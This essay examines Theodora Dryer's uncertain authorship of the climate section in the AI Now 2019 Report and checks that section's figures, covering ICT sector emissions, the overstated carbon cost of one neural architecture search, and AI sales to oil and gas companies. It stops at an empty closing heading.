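# Theodora Dryer and the climate analysis in the AI Now 2019 Report

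## The report, its authors and what can be credited to Dryer

The *AI Now 2019 Report* by Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2019) is a 100-page survey of the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Now Institute at New York University published it on 12 December 2019. Its sixteen authors made twelve recommendations to policymakers, advocates and researchers. Two of these concern the climate, as does a short section, at about pages 47 to 49, on the technology industry's emissions and its business with oil and gas companies. Theodora Dryer, a historian of computing who had finished her doctorate that year, was one of the sixteen authors. Nothing on record shows that she wrote the climate section, though readers could easily assume she did because she later led AI Now's research on climate and water.

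Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker co-founded AI Now. According to Stanford HAI's profile *Kate Crawford*, the institute draws on computer science, social science and law to study what AI does to society. It published a report every year. The previous edition, the *AI Now Report 2018* by Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), had ten authors, not including Dryer.

The AI Now 2019 Report mainly argues that AI widens existing inequalities of power. Most of the organisations that buy AI systems, such as employers, landlords, police forces and border agencies, already have authority over other people. A landlord who installs facial recognition learns more about the tenants but tells them nothing more about himself or herself. Crawford and colleagues took much of their material from people resisting such uses, including tenants' groups, and Latinx activists and students who protested against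 technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies.

Climate fits this argument less obviously. Two of the sixteen, Roel Dobbe and Whittaker, had made the connection that October in an AI Now post, "AI and Climate Change". They wrote that poor people, people of colour and people in developing countries suffer first from extreme weather, while Amazon and other technology companies sell surveillance tools for use against people seeking asylum at the US border. Climate was still a minor theme in the report, with about three pages in a hundred.

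### Four terms

A *carbon footprint* is the amount of greenhouse gas an activity causes. Analysts usually state it as a weight of carbon dioxide, converting methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. *Compute* is the amount of calculation needed to build or run an AI model. Engineers can count it in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. *Training* builds a model from data. A computer makes a prediction, measures the error, changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a very large number of times. Each later use of the finished model needs far less compute, though the uses add up. The *ICT sector* (information and communications technology) includes all kinds of devices, networks and data centres. AI is only one part of it, so an emissions figure for the sector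 also covers activities other than AI.

Estimating the carbon dioxide emitted by a computation requires knowing how much electricity the chips and cooling use and how that electricity is generated. The same training run emits far more on a grid that burns coal than on one that runs on hydropower. Dobbe and Whittaker thought the calculations were easy, but outsiders lacked the data, which the companies kept to themselves.

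### Who wrote the climate pages

AI Now does not credit any section of the report to any author. The names are in alphabetical order from Crawford to Whittaker, except that Kaziunas comes before Kak, so Dryer's third place does not show how much she contributed. Shortening the list to "Crawford, Dobbe, Dryer and others" in a citation makes her look like a principal author, when she was a junior researcher in her first months at the institute.

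The October post is better evidence. AI Now Institute's list of its own climate publications dates it to 17 October 2019, eight weeks to the day before the report came out. The occasion was the global climate strike of 20 September, which workers from twelve technology companies had joined. Endnote 371 of the report is a citation of the post, and the debt goes well beyond one note, because the climate section repeats much of the post's wording:

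- Dobbe and Whittaker describe "a dominant belief that 'bigger is better'" in AI research, and the same phrase stands in the climate section.
- In both texts the companies' work on efficient data centres is "a step in the right direction" that does not "come close to tackling the problem".
- Both have Amazon "luring potential customers" in the oil and gas industry.

The post and the report also overlap somewhat on policy. The first of the post's seven proposals was mandatory transparency about energy and carbon, and one of the report's two climate recommendations is much the same.

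A good part of the climate section therefore comes from a post credited to Dobbe and Whittaker, not to Dryer. It is unclear who adapted the post for the report. Dobbe and Whittaker may have shortened it themselves, a colleague may have done it for them, or several people may have worked on it, as often happens in a report with sixteen names on the cover. In a closing note, Dobbe and Whittaker thank their unnamed "AI Now colleagues for providing input", and Dryer may have been one of them. Her share in the climate pages is unknown, because no statement by her or any co-author about who wrote them has come to light.

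### Cloud seeding and Indigenous data

Dryer's own research does appear elsewhere in the report. Endnote 339 cites a chapter of her doctoral dissertation, in a passage on Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. The subject is close enough to her research that she may well have written the passage. But a co-author could have added the note, so the citation proves only that somebody at AI Now knew her work.

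Dryer (2019), in *Designing Certainty*, wrote a history of one statistical tool, the confidence interval, between 1920 and 1970. The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman devised it. Suppose that a researcher wants to know the average sugar content of a field of beets, θ, and can test only a sample. From the sample she calculates a lower limit L and an upper limit U, by a rule that satisfies

P(L ≤ θ ≤ U) = 0.95

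whatever the true value of θ may be. The 95 percent describes the rule. If she drew a great many samples, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain θ. It does not give the chance that the one interval in front of her contains it, although people constantly read it that way.

Dryer studies how people get from calculation to decision. She uses the term "(un)certainty work" for turning data into a statement of probability, and then turning that statement into a claim firm enough to act on. She traces the practice from beet farming in interwar Poland through New Deal agriculture and wartime bombing to weather control. In her account, each declared crisis gave planners a reason to build new systems of calculation, which tended to leave power with those who already had it. She also coined the term "computing landscapes" for the places that such calculation alters, including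 Navajo and Hopi land.

The note refers to the chapter "Computing Cloud Seeds", which covers 1940 to 1970. Cloud seeding is the attempt to make rain by releasing silver iodide or a similar substance into clouds. Dryer (2024) outlines this history in *Your Artificial Future is Repulsive*, a later essay that draws on the dissertation. During a drought in the American Southwest in the 1940s and 1950s, private companies with military surplus equipment sold rainmaking to water authorities, farm unions and tribal governments. In 1952 an Arizona firm, the Precipitation Control Company, took money from the Navajo Tribal Council on the promise of rain the next year. The council refused a second season in 1953, remarking, "It only rains over white men."

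Cloud seeding experiments needed statistics because rainfall varies so much by itself. A wet month after seeding doesn't show that the seeding worked. An experimenter has to compare many seeded clouds with many unseeded ones and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. According to Dryer, statisticians widely agreed by the early 1960s that no such difference had appeared. The programmes went on anyway. They were profitable and had produced a large amount of rainfall data, and the need for still more data became a reason to continue.

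Dryer concludes that a century of results has shown cloud seeding to be an "artificial" promise. Her evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, since failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. This objection does not affect her other point, that companies and agencies experimented over Navajo and Hopi land and kept the measurements, and the people who lived there had little say in either.

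The report's argument for Indigenous data sovereignty rests on the long history of governments collecting figures about Indigenous peoples and using them to rule. Dryer's dissertation connects with that argument through cloud seeding, a case in which the data concerned weather and water. The case shows that the claim to sovereignty extends to land as well as to personal records. The dissertation treats climate as something people tried to engineer from aircraft, and its stated argument hardly touches on emissions from computers or data centres.

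### From water to carbon

Dryer came to AI Now as a historian. She took a first degree at St. John's College in Santa Fe, a master's in the history and philosophy of science at Leeds, and a doctorate at the University of California, San Diego. She thanks Crawford, Whittaker and the AI Now team for "seeing my vision" in her dissertation acknowledgements, so she knew them before she had finished. AI Now hired her as a postdoctoral researcher after she had defended the dissertation, according to her fellowship page at the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine. *The New Critical History of Surveillance and Human Data* (Dryer, 2019), a journal article she published in November 2019, a month before the report, discussed recent histories of data and quantification, not climate or energy.

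For the next two years Dryer's subject was water. *AI and its Computing Landscapes*, her abstract for an invited talk at the American Physical Society's March 2020 meeting, covers three aspects of AI and the environment: algorithms in water policy, weather modification, and farm technology. It does not list energy use among them. Automated water management was spreading in response to the climate crisis, and she worried that the people most at risk from that crisis often could not see the data.

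By February 2021, Dryer was AI Now's Lead Research Scholar for Climate and Water, according to the programme of *A Digital and Green Transition* (2021), a webinar held by the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. This was fourteen months after the report, so the title shows what AI Now wanted her to do next but is little evidence of what she had done in the autumn of 2019.

The largest product of the job was *Water Justice and Technology* (Anson, Ballestero and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays that AI Now published in January 2022 with the Center for Interdisciplinary Environmental Justice. Dryer edited it and wrote the introduction. *Water Justice and Technology* examines government spending on water during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the United States, the money came from two relief laws worth 2.2 and 1.9 trillion dollars. Dryer argues that much of the water relief went, directly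 or indirectly, to technology companies, and that few of the agencies in charge had properly consulted Indigenous governments or the communities that used the water. One of her examples is Flint, Michigan, which has had a long crisis over its drinking water. Flint had won 94.7 million dollars in relief but had not yet spent it, because local leaders first had to work through outdated compliance rules.

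Some of the essays are in tension with the October post, in which Dobbe and Whittaker urged policymakers to join technology regulation to a "green new deal". In the closing essay, a challenge to Green New Deal activists, the partner organisation objects to plans that cut carbon by expanding the use of electric vehicles, because mining for their batteries damages Indigenous land. In another essay, Sage Gerson treats hydroelectric dams as a mistaken low-carbon solution that drives people from their homes. Electric vehicles and dams would both count as improvements in a footprint measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. Dryer wrote neither essay, but she chose to publish them.

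Her own writing on carbon came in 2023. In *Computing Net Zero*, Lin, Dryer and Rodgers (2023) argue that there are no quick fixes for climate change, only responses, and that some of these, such as carbon accounting that itself needs heavy computing, may add to the damage. The article appeared in an issue of the magazine Branch that Dryer edited with Tamara Kneese. Another piece in the issue raises the prospect that technology companies will gain a monopoly over the tools and data that other industries need to cut their emissions.

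Dryer goes furthest in her 2024 essay, which describes what she calls the "carbon-energy paradigm". She argues that energy and carbon are not neutral quantities. The modern idea of energy took shape with the steam engine and British industry, and governments have treated growth in energy use as a mark of civilisation ever since. The rich countries that burned most of the fuel now control how emissions are counted and the policies that depend on those counts. "Energy consumption cannot really be reduced to carbon counts," she writes, because a total in tonnes leaves out who profited and who lives beside the mine.

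Dryer's criticism may also apply to the 2019 report, although she does not list it among her references and her named targets are net-zero pledges, carbon markets and the UN's climate panel. She complains that scholars who criticise AI have taken up environmental justice as a topic and offer "algorithmic audits" as the remedy, which is close to her former institute's work. She also argues at length against the environmental impact statement, which US law has required before major federal projects since 1970. Developers often supply the analysis for these statements. In Colorado in 1976, according to a local representative, the federal land agency told only the coal companies that it was preparing one, and not the seven counties that the mines would affect. Anyone who calls for a similar assessment for AI, as the 2019 report did, has to explain why it would work better.

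Dryer disagrees with Dobbe and Whittaker about carbon figures less than her tone suggests. She herself cites an estimate of more than 250,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for six months of the war in Gaza, and asks what the number is for if nobody demands an end to the military technology and the occupation behind it. She also puts these emissions at nearly four percent "on the global register", which cannot be right, because 250,000 tonnes is less than a thousandth of one percent of what the world emits in a year. She objects to counts without context, but the October post did give some context. Dobbe and Whittaker wanted the accounts to cover mining, labour and waste along the whole supply chain, and they distrusted what companies reported about themselves. They expected fuller figures that the public could check to help regulators act. By 2024, Dryer had spent years on cases where the figures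 were plentiful and the people with power over the land or the water still did as they liked.

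## The carbon figures: a whole industry and a single model

Crawford and colleagues took both main numbers in their climate section from other researchers' papers, by way of the October post. They wrote that the ICT sector would cause 3.0 to 3.6 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, and that training "one AI model" had emitted about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. The sector total has proved fairly accurate, although the data-centre part was nearly four times too large. The figure for one model was about 88 times too high, but training one of OpenAI's models in 2020 did emit more than 600,000 pounds.

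### The sector estimate

The 3.0 to 3.6 percent comes from Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018), in *Assessing ICT global emissions footprint*. Lotfi Belkhir, of McMaster University in Canada, and Ahmed Elmeligi added the emissions from making and running consumer devices to those from running networks and data centres. Freitag, Berners-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The real climate and transformative impact of ICT*, reviewed this estimate along with its main rivals. They found that it relied on old data, from 2008 for data centres and from 2008 to 2012 for networks. Dobbe and Whittaker did tell their readers about the 2008 data. To reach 2020, Belkhir and Elmeligi had assumed exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage each year. The choice of percentage matters a great deal, since over twelve years growth of 12 percent a year nearly quadruples a total, while growth of 1 percent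 adds about an eighth.

Better data came out in February 2020, two months after the AI Now report. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) worked up from the equipment data centres had installed and the electricity it used. Their total for 2018 was about 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours), or 1 percent of the world's electricity, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020), a digest from the Aspen Global Change Institute. That was only 6 percent more than in 2010, although computing capacity had grown by 550 percent, so the energy needed for each unit of computing must have fallen by about 84 percent.

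Freitag and colleagues converted the 205 TWh into roughly 129 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Belkhir and Elmeligi had projected 495 million tonnes for data centres in 2020, which Belkhir later told the reviewers was too high. Belkhir and Elmeligi's average estimate for the whole sector was 1,207 million tonnes. Replacing the 495 million with 129 million lowers that to about 840 million, and lowers the middle of their range from 3.3 to 2.3 percent.

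The total used to calculate the percentage is also a problem. Freitag and colleagues put Belkhir and Elmeligi's estimate at 1.9 to 2.3 percent of global emissions, not 3.0 to 3.6. The tonnage seems to be the same. 1,207 million tonnes is 3.3 percent of about 37 billion tonnes, close to the world's output of carbon dioxide alone, and 2.1 percent of about 57 billion, roughly the total with methane and the other greenhouse gases included. Dobbe and Whittaker wrote of "global greenhouse emissions", so the lower percentage is the right one for their sentence. In McMaster University's *Study shows smartphones harm the environment*, Belkhir himself said of the sector's share, "Today it sits at about 1.5%", which is hard to reconcile with a share of at least 3 percent two years later.

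Even so, 3.0 to 3.6 percent falls within the wider of two ranges that Freitag and colleagues give for 2020. Their first range, which includes televisions, is 1.8 to 2.8 percent, and it rises to 2.1 to 3.9 percent when they add supply-chain emissions that the usual methods leave out. Belkhir and Elmeligi left out televisions and much of the supply chain, and these omissions happen to offset their overestimate of data-centre emissions. Among the lower estimates, Jens Malmodin's figure of 690 million tonnes in 2020 draws on the most recent data, but he works for the network company Ericsson and got some of his data under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't check those.

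The comparisons with aviation and Japan come right after this estimate in the October post and have no source of their own. Aviation emitted about 940 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018, so "comparable" is fair with or without the correction. Japan was emitting roughly 1.2 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The uncorrected estimate for the sector only just matches that, and correcting the data centre figure leaves it well short.

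These figures are little help in estimating AI's footprint. According to Dobbe and Whittaker, data centres made up 45 percent of the sector's footprint and networks 24 percent, which leaves nearly a third for phones, computers and other devices. Even the data-centre figure is based on data from 2008, which can hardly include the kind of AI that worried AI Now, because the boom in large training runs began around 2012.

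The forecast of 14 percent by 2040 extends the same curve for twenty more years, assuming growth goes "unchecked". The percentage is the sector's projected emissions in 2040 as a share of the world's emissions in 2016, not of the world's emissions in 2040. Belkhir and Elmeligi considered exponential growth their most realistic scenario, not a worst case, and offered slower, linear growth as the conservative one.

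### One model and 626,155 pounds

The other number comes from the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, wanted researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of AI that deals with text) to see what their experiments cost. They ran several well-known language models for up to a day each, recorded the power that the chips drew, and took the full training times from the developers' own papers. Then they calculated:

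energy (kWh) = 1.58 × hours × average power (watts) ÷ 1,000

carbon dioxide (pounds) = 0.954 × energy

The 1.58 allows for cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and 0.954 pounds is the average emission per kilowatt-hour in the United States. The larger version of the Transformer, a translation model from Google, drew 1,515 watts for 84 hours. This comes to 201 kWh and 192 pounds. Strubell and colleagues' results were as follows, with kilograms added:

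| Computation | Pounds of CO2 | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (base) | 26 | 12 |
| Transformer (big) | 192 | 87 |
| ELMo | 262 | 119 |
| BERT (base) | 1,438 | 652 |
| Neural architecture search | 626,155 | 284,019 |

AI Now used the last row, which covers a whole neural architecture search rather than one model. In such a search, a program tries out a large number of model designs, drops the poor ones early and trains the promising ones for longer. This search, by David So and colleagues at Google, went through 15,000 designs and ended with an improved translation model, the Evolved Transformer. The mistake is understandable, and journalists made it too, because the summary table on the first page of Strubell and colleagues' paper lists the search under the heading "Training one model". Stanford HAI's *AI's Carbon Footprint Problem* (2020) instead used the BERT figure from the same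 paper and reported that training a language system produced 1,400 pounds.

The arithmetic behind the flight comparison is sound. Dobbe and Whittaker rounded 284,019 kilograms up to 300,000 and equated it with 125 round trips from New York to Beijing, or 2,400 kilograms a trip. Strubell and colleagues give 1,984 pounds, or 900 kilograms, for one passenger between New York and San Francisco. Beijing is about 2.65 times as far from New York as San Francisco is, so the same rate gives 2,385 kilograms. Training BERT produced about a quarter of the emissions of one Beijing trip.

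Strubell and colleagues had a better example of the hidden emissions from AI research, but AI Now did not use it. They went through the full logs of a real project, the development of a language system that Strubell had built with others. Training the system once emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. Developing it took 4,789 separate jobs over 172 days and emitted 78,468 pounds, or nearly 36 tonnes, about 2,000 times as much as a single run.

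In 2021 Google corrected the figure for the search in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which the researchers who had run the search helped write. The search by So's team had tested designs on a small stand-in model, not the full-sized one that Strubell and colleagues had assumed. The stand-in took 2.3 times less computing time per step and handled an eighth of the data at each step, so it needed one chip instead of eight. Together these differences reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, from 284 tonnes to 15.2. Google's own chips also did 3.3 times as much work for the same energy as the ones Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and its data centre had an energy overhead of 10 percent rather than 58. The final figure is 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the original and equivalent to fewer than two trips to Beijing instead of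 125.

Only the factor of 18.7 corrects a mistake. The rest of the difference arises because Strubell and colleagues set out to estimate the search's emissions in an average American data centre, not in Google's. Google's secrecy contributed to the mistake. Strubell and colleagues knew that the search had taken 32,623 hours on a Google chip, but they left the emissions for that row blank because the chip's power had not been published. Patterson and colleagues later gave it as 208 watts. With that figure, Strubell and colleagues' own formula gives about 4.6 tonnes. The missing power figure therefore accounts for most of the difference, which is a better argument for disclosure than the number AI Now printed.

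Patterson and colleagues concede that the details of the search were hard to find in So's paper. They also found that an ordinary run of the larger Transformer on standard chips used 316 kWh, not the 201 that Strubell and colleagues had estimated, so the small figures in the table may be too low. Strubell seems to have accepted the correction. Patterson and colleagues thank her in their acknowledgements for several suggestions, including that Google add data on five large recent models.

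One of the five models was GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 in a Microsoft data centre. Patterson and colleagues estimate that its training used 1,287 megawatt-hours and, assuming the average American electricity mix, emitted 552 tonnes, about as much as 230 trips to Beijing. This is almost twice the 284 tonnes that AI Now had wrongly given for one model, and it excludes failed attempts and preliminary experiments.

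### Whether bigger models mean more carbon

AI Now argues that AI researchers' belief that "bigger is better" leads companies to train models with more and more compute, which raises emissions. As evidence of the growth in compute, the report cites a 2018 finding by OpenAI that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. (The October post gives 3.5 months.) At that pace, compute grows by a factor of 11.5 a year. Under Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in chips that the post gives as a doubling every 18 months, it would grow by a factor of 1.6.

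Dobbe and Whittaker called the belief that bigger models are better "inherently flawed". Some evidence supported this in 2019. Strubell and colleagues reported that the architecture search improved translation by only 0.1 points on BLEU, a standard score for comparing machine translations with human ones, and cost at least 150,000 dollars in computing. But the belief has proved largely correct. Larger models kept getting more capable, and GPT-3 could take on new tasks without retraining. This strengthens AI Now's case on emissions, because companies would have had no reason to keep paying for larger models if size had brought no benefit.

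The doubling time did not last, and could not have. If it had continued for six years after GPT-3, a training run in 2026 would use 2.4 million times as much compute. On GPT-3's chips, that would take about 3,000 TWh, seven times the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2024. Even with chips ten times as efficient, a single run would take 300 TWh. OpenAI had described a period in which companies went from using a few chips to using thousands, and the cost of the chips and the supply of power soon limit that kind of growth.

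The carbon emitted per unit of compute also varies. GShard-600B, a translation model that Google trained in 2020, has 619 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), against 175 billion for GPT-3, but its training emitted 4.3 tonnes, 128 times less than GPT-3's. GShard uses only a small part of its parameters for each word, so its training needed 24 times fewer calculations. Its chips and data centre were also more efficient, so it used 53 times less electricity. The emissions figure also deducts the clean power that Google had bought for the site.

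Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80 to 90 percent of computing for machine learning goes into using finished models rather than training them. AI Now's example does not include this use. A search can also save energy later. The Evolved Transformer needed less energy to train than the design it replaced, and Google avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions by using it for one later model, a chatbot called Meena. That saving was 15 times the emissions from the search, but it would not have offset them if the search had really emitted 284 tonnes.

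### Efficiency, rebound and the electricity since

Dobbe and Whittaker warned that efficiency would not solve the problem, because of the rebound effect, in which a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it. They cited a study of ride-sharing in Paris in which extra car use cancelled 68 to 77 percent of the carbon savings. They also pointed out that internet traffic had grown 1.7 million times between 1997 and 2017, while chip efficiency had only doubled every two years, which amounts to about a thousandfold increase over the same period.

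Traffic is a poor guide to energy use, however. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that the power network equipment draws depends on the number and speed of its connections, and hardly on how much data passes through. If energy use had grown in step with traffic, it would have increased more than a thousandfold in those twenty years, but the actual change was nowhere near that.

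Masanet and colleagues' result is better evidence for the warning, although people usually cite it as evidence against. Between 2010 and 2018, the energy needed for each unit of computing fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Data centres still used slightly more electricity at the end of that period, because growth in computing offset the entire saving. Only the growth caused by cheaper computing is strictly a rebound, and the size of that share is unknown. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that cheaper training may lead more people to train models.

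Data centres' electricity use has risen quickly since then. They used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). That is twice Masanet and colleagues' figure for 2018. The ratio is approximate because the two totals come from different models, but Carbon Trust's *Information and Communications Technology (ICT)* also shows a rise of 54 percent between 2020 and 2024, and of 70 percent in the United States. The IEA expects American data centres to use more electricity in 2030 than the country's production of steel, aluminium, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined.

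In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Google researchers Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued that good practice could cut the energy for training by up to 100 times and the emissions by up to 1,000 times. Their forecast depended on the whole field adopting such practice and covered only training, so the rise in data-centre electricity use does not refute it. The rise does show that efficient methods were not enough to hold down the total. *The belief in Moore's Law is undermining ICT climate action* (2024) points out that large AI companies have exceeded their own emission targets.

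AI Now was therefore right about the direction, and earlier than most, but the evidence on scale supports it less well. At the rate Freitag and colleagues used, 415 TWh comes to about 260 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, less than half a percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. That total covers video, storage and everything else data centres do, so the share from running AI must be smaller still. It is also only about half of what Belkhir and Elmeligi had projected for data centres four years earlier.

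Their forecast of 14 percent for 2040, roughly 5 billion tonnes, also looks too high. Data-centre electricity use grew by about 11 percent a year between 2020 and 2024, faster than the 7.5 percent a year that the forecast implies for the whole sector. If that growth continued until 2040 and the electricity became no cleaner, data centres would emit about 1.5 billion tonnes. Phones, computers and networks would have to emit the other 3.5 billion, about four times what the entire sector emitted in 2020 on the corrected figures.

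## AI sold to oil and gas companies

Crawford and colleagues also accused Amazon, Microsoft and Google of marketing AI to oil and gas companies to help them find and pump fuel faster. This business existed then and still does. Nobody outside the companies knows how much extra oil it has produced, because AI Now's examples show only marketing and client lists, and the best available figure is a forecast by a seller and its customer. If that forecast was right, one contract could add thousands of times the emissions from training GPT-3.

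### The strike of September 2019

Technology workers made this charge before AI Now did. Tech Workers Coalition's *Climate Strike*, the web page calling on them to join the climate strike of 20 September 2019, lists four demands of employers: zero carbon emissions by 2030, no contracts with fossil fuel companies, no funding of climate denial, and no harm to climate refugees and the most exposed communities. Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 56* (2019), a newsletter sent three days before the strike, has the same list. AI Now's Amazon and Microsoft examples had already appeared on the strike page, and several of the page's sentences recur almost word for word in the October post.

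Fortune's *Is the tech sector going on climate strike* (2019) reported that more than 1,000 Amazon employees had signed up by 17 September for the first walkout at the company's headquarters in its 25 years. They wanted Amazon to stop customising cloud contracts to speed up oil and gas extraction. That demand would still have let oil companies rent ordinary computing.

On 12 September, a Microsoft employee asked the chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether selling cloud services to fossil fuel companies was ethical. Nadella replied that these companies were investing in cleaner energy and that none of their chief executives denied climate change, according to employees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Big Tech’s eco-pledges aren’t slowing its pursuit of Big Oil* (2019). Five days later, Microsoft announced a deal with Chevron and the oilfield services company Schlumberger. On the day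 of the strike, a small group of Microsoft workers stood outside headquarters with signs, including one that read "No Azure For Oil", referring to Microsoft's cloud service.

### What the examples show

Oil companies can use AI to interpret the surveys they conduct when looking for oil. A survey crew sends sound waves into the ground and times the echoes from the layers of rock. One survey can yield more than a million gigabytes of data, and geophysicists may spend months interpreting the resulting three-dimensional map. In *Episode 28* of his podcast, the clean-energy commentator Assaad Razzouk explains that image-recognition software can mark out the rock formations for them. Greenpeace's report *Oil in the Cloud* (2020) describes other uses, such as estimating missing survey data and predicting when a pipeline will need repair.

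AI Now's Amazon example is a session at the company's 2018 conference called "Predicting the Next Oil Field in Seconds with Machine Learning". The session was a sales pitch that went beyond Amazon's known business. Greenpeace found that Amazon's contracts were mostly in pipelines, shipping and storage, the stages after extraction. One exception was Novi Labs, a company using Amazon's cloud that Shell had hired to try out well-planning software in the Permian Basin, the large shale field in Texas and New Mexico.

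The Microsoft example, an event called "Empowering Oil & Gas with AI", is marketing too, but this one had large contracts behind it. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft inks seven-year cloud deal with Chevron in win for Azure*, Chevron chose Azure in 2017 as its "primary cloud" for seven years, to handle data from drill sensors and cut costs. In a later customer story about Chevron, Microsoft credits its software with greater efficiency and safer work, but that is not evidence that Chevron produced more oil.

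Dobbe and Whittaker said only that Google's cloud business had an energy division. They could have made a stronger case. Google had hired Darryl Willis, who had spent 25 years at BP, to run the division, and had signed an agreement with the French company Total to develop AI for analysing underground data in oil and gas exploration and production, as Gizmodo reported. But Willis had left for Microsoft in August 2019, before either AI Now text came out, and Google later dropped its separate oil and gas unit.

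C3 IoT, an AI company, started out serving the shift to renewable energy and then took on Shell, Baker Hughes and Engie as clients. Dobbe and Whittaker wrote that the company helped them "expedite their extraction of fossil fuel". A list of clients can't show that C3 IoT sped up extraction, and Engie is a particularly weak example because the French gas and electricity utility had sold its oil and gas production business in 2018.

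None of the four examples includes a measured increase in output.

### Two claims about money

Crawford and colleagues cite Logic magazine for the claim that oil and gas make up 30 percent of the "total addressable market", the revenue a seller could earn if every possible customer bought. The article, "Oil Is the New Data", came out in November 2019, so AI Now added the figure after the October post. An anonymous Microsoft engineer wrote the article about a trip to Kazakhstan, where Chevron managers wanted to raise production at the Tengiz field from 600,000 barrels a day to a million. They also hoped to use AI to watch their workers, according to Business Insider's *An anonymous Microsoft engineer appears to have written a chilling account* (2019). Razzouk retells the article at length, with many of its numbers, but does not mention the 30 percent.

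Other estimates are much lower. Vivek Chidambaram of the consultancy Accenture told the Los Angeles Times that the industry spent about 20 billion dollars a year on cloud services, or 10 percent of the market. BloombergNEF, a research firm that Greenpeace cites, put oil companies' spending on cloud computing and advanced analytics at 2.5 billion dollars in 2020, rising to 15.7 billion by 2030. Neither estimate refutes the 30 percent figure, because potential revenue can exceed actual spending. But they make the figure a poor guide to how much cloud companies depended on oil, and it is best treated as unconfirmed.

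The claim about climate denial is too broad for its source. Dobbe and Whittaker wrote that the Guardian had revealed "massive amounts of money" going from tech companies to groups that campaign against climate laws and promote denial, but the Guardian's article was about Google. ThinkProgress' *Amazon, Google, and Microsoft are quietly helping Big Oil destroy the climate* reported that two members of Congress had already criticised Google that year for supporting a conference that promoted climate denial. A Google spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's renewable energy. The campaign group Kairos accuses the large technology companies collectively, but for belonging to trade associations that lobby against climate policy. Membership is weaker evidence than a donation to a group that denies climate change, because a company may join a trade association for other reasons.

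### Enabled emissions

The usual rules for emissions accounting cover what a company burns, the electricity it buys, its supply chain, and the use of its products. If ExxonMobil uses Microsoft's software to pump more oil, Microsoft has to count the electricity for the servers, and ExxonMobil counts the burning of the oil because oil is the product it sells. Microsoft's footprint does not include the emissions from burning the extra oil.

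The rule has a sensible basis. A footprint is a tally of emissions that occurred, whereas enabled emissions are a difference:

enabled emissions = emissions with the product − emissions without it

Nobody can observe how much oil ExxonMobil would have pumped if it had never hired Microsoft. Several suppliers may also have been necessary for the same barrel, including the rig maker, the pipeline builder and the bank, and attributing all of its emissions to each of them would count those emissions several times. But if a company leaves out the emissions its products enable altogether, it can report a shrinking footprint while those products raise the world's total.

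Greenpeace tried to put a number on one contract. In February 2019 ExxonMobil and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's technology could raise production in the Permian by "as much as" 50,000 barrels a day by 2025, counting gas by its energy content. ExxonMobil expected to produce about a million barrels a day there, so the increase would be 5 percent. The calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Result per year |
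|---|---|---|
| Oil and other liquids | 86% of 50,000 barrels × 365 | 15.7 million barrels |
| Gas | 14% of 50,000 × 6,000 cubic feet × 365 | 15.3 billion cubic feet |
| CO2 from the liquids | 15.7 million × 0.43 tonnes | 6.75 million tonnes |
| CO2 from the gas | 15,330 million cubic feet × 55.1 tonnes per million | 0.84 million tonnes |
| Liquids and gas together | 6.75 + 0.84 | 7.6 million tonnes |
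| Net increase, liquids only | 6.75 × 0.5 | 3.4 million tonnes |

The last row adjusts for the effect on the world market. Extra oil from Texas lowers the price slightly, so some producers elsewhere cut back and buyers burn a little more. Greenpeace used an estimate from a review of oil market research that each additional barrel raises world consumption by about half a barrel, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. That range gives emissions of 1.4 to 5.4 million tonnes. Microsoft's own footprint was about 16 million tonnes at the time, so the central estimate is 21 percent of it, with a range of 8 to 34 percent.

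The half-barrel assumption is in the middle of the range, though Greenpeace calls it "very conservative". Greenpeace was cautious in leaving the gas out of the net figure. It also left out leaks and flaring (burning off unwanted gas) at the wells, and including them would raise the total.

A much bigger assumption is that all 50,000 barrels would be produced and that none would have been without Microsoft. OGV Energy's *Big Oil has finally joined the digital revolution* attributes the number to ExxonMobil, while Greenpeace attributes it to Microsoft. Both companies had an interest in a high number, and "as much as" makes it a maximum. No measured result has surfaced to compare it with. ExxonMobil's total output for 2025 would not show whether the number was right either, because in 2024 the company bought Pioneer, another large Permian producer.

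Even so, emissions of 3.4 million tonnes a year are about 6,000 times those from training GPT-3, and 2.6 percent of what all the world's data centres emitted in 2018. If the software delivered only a tenth of the promised barrels, the emissions would still be about 600 times those from training GPT-3. AI Now gave more prominence to the footprint of a single model, but the sale of AI to oil companies may well have been the larger problem.

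### The case for the defence

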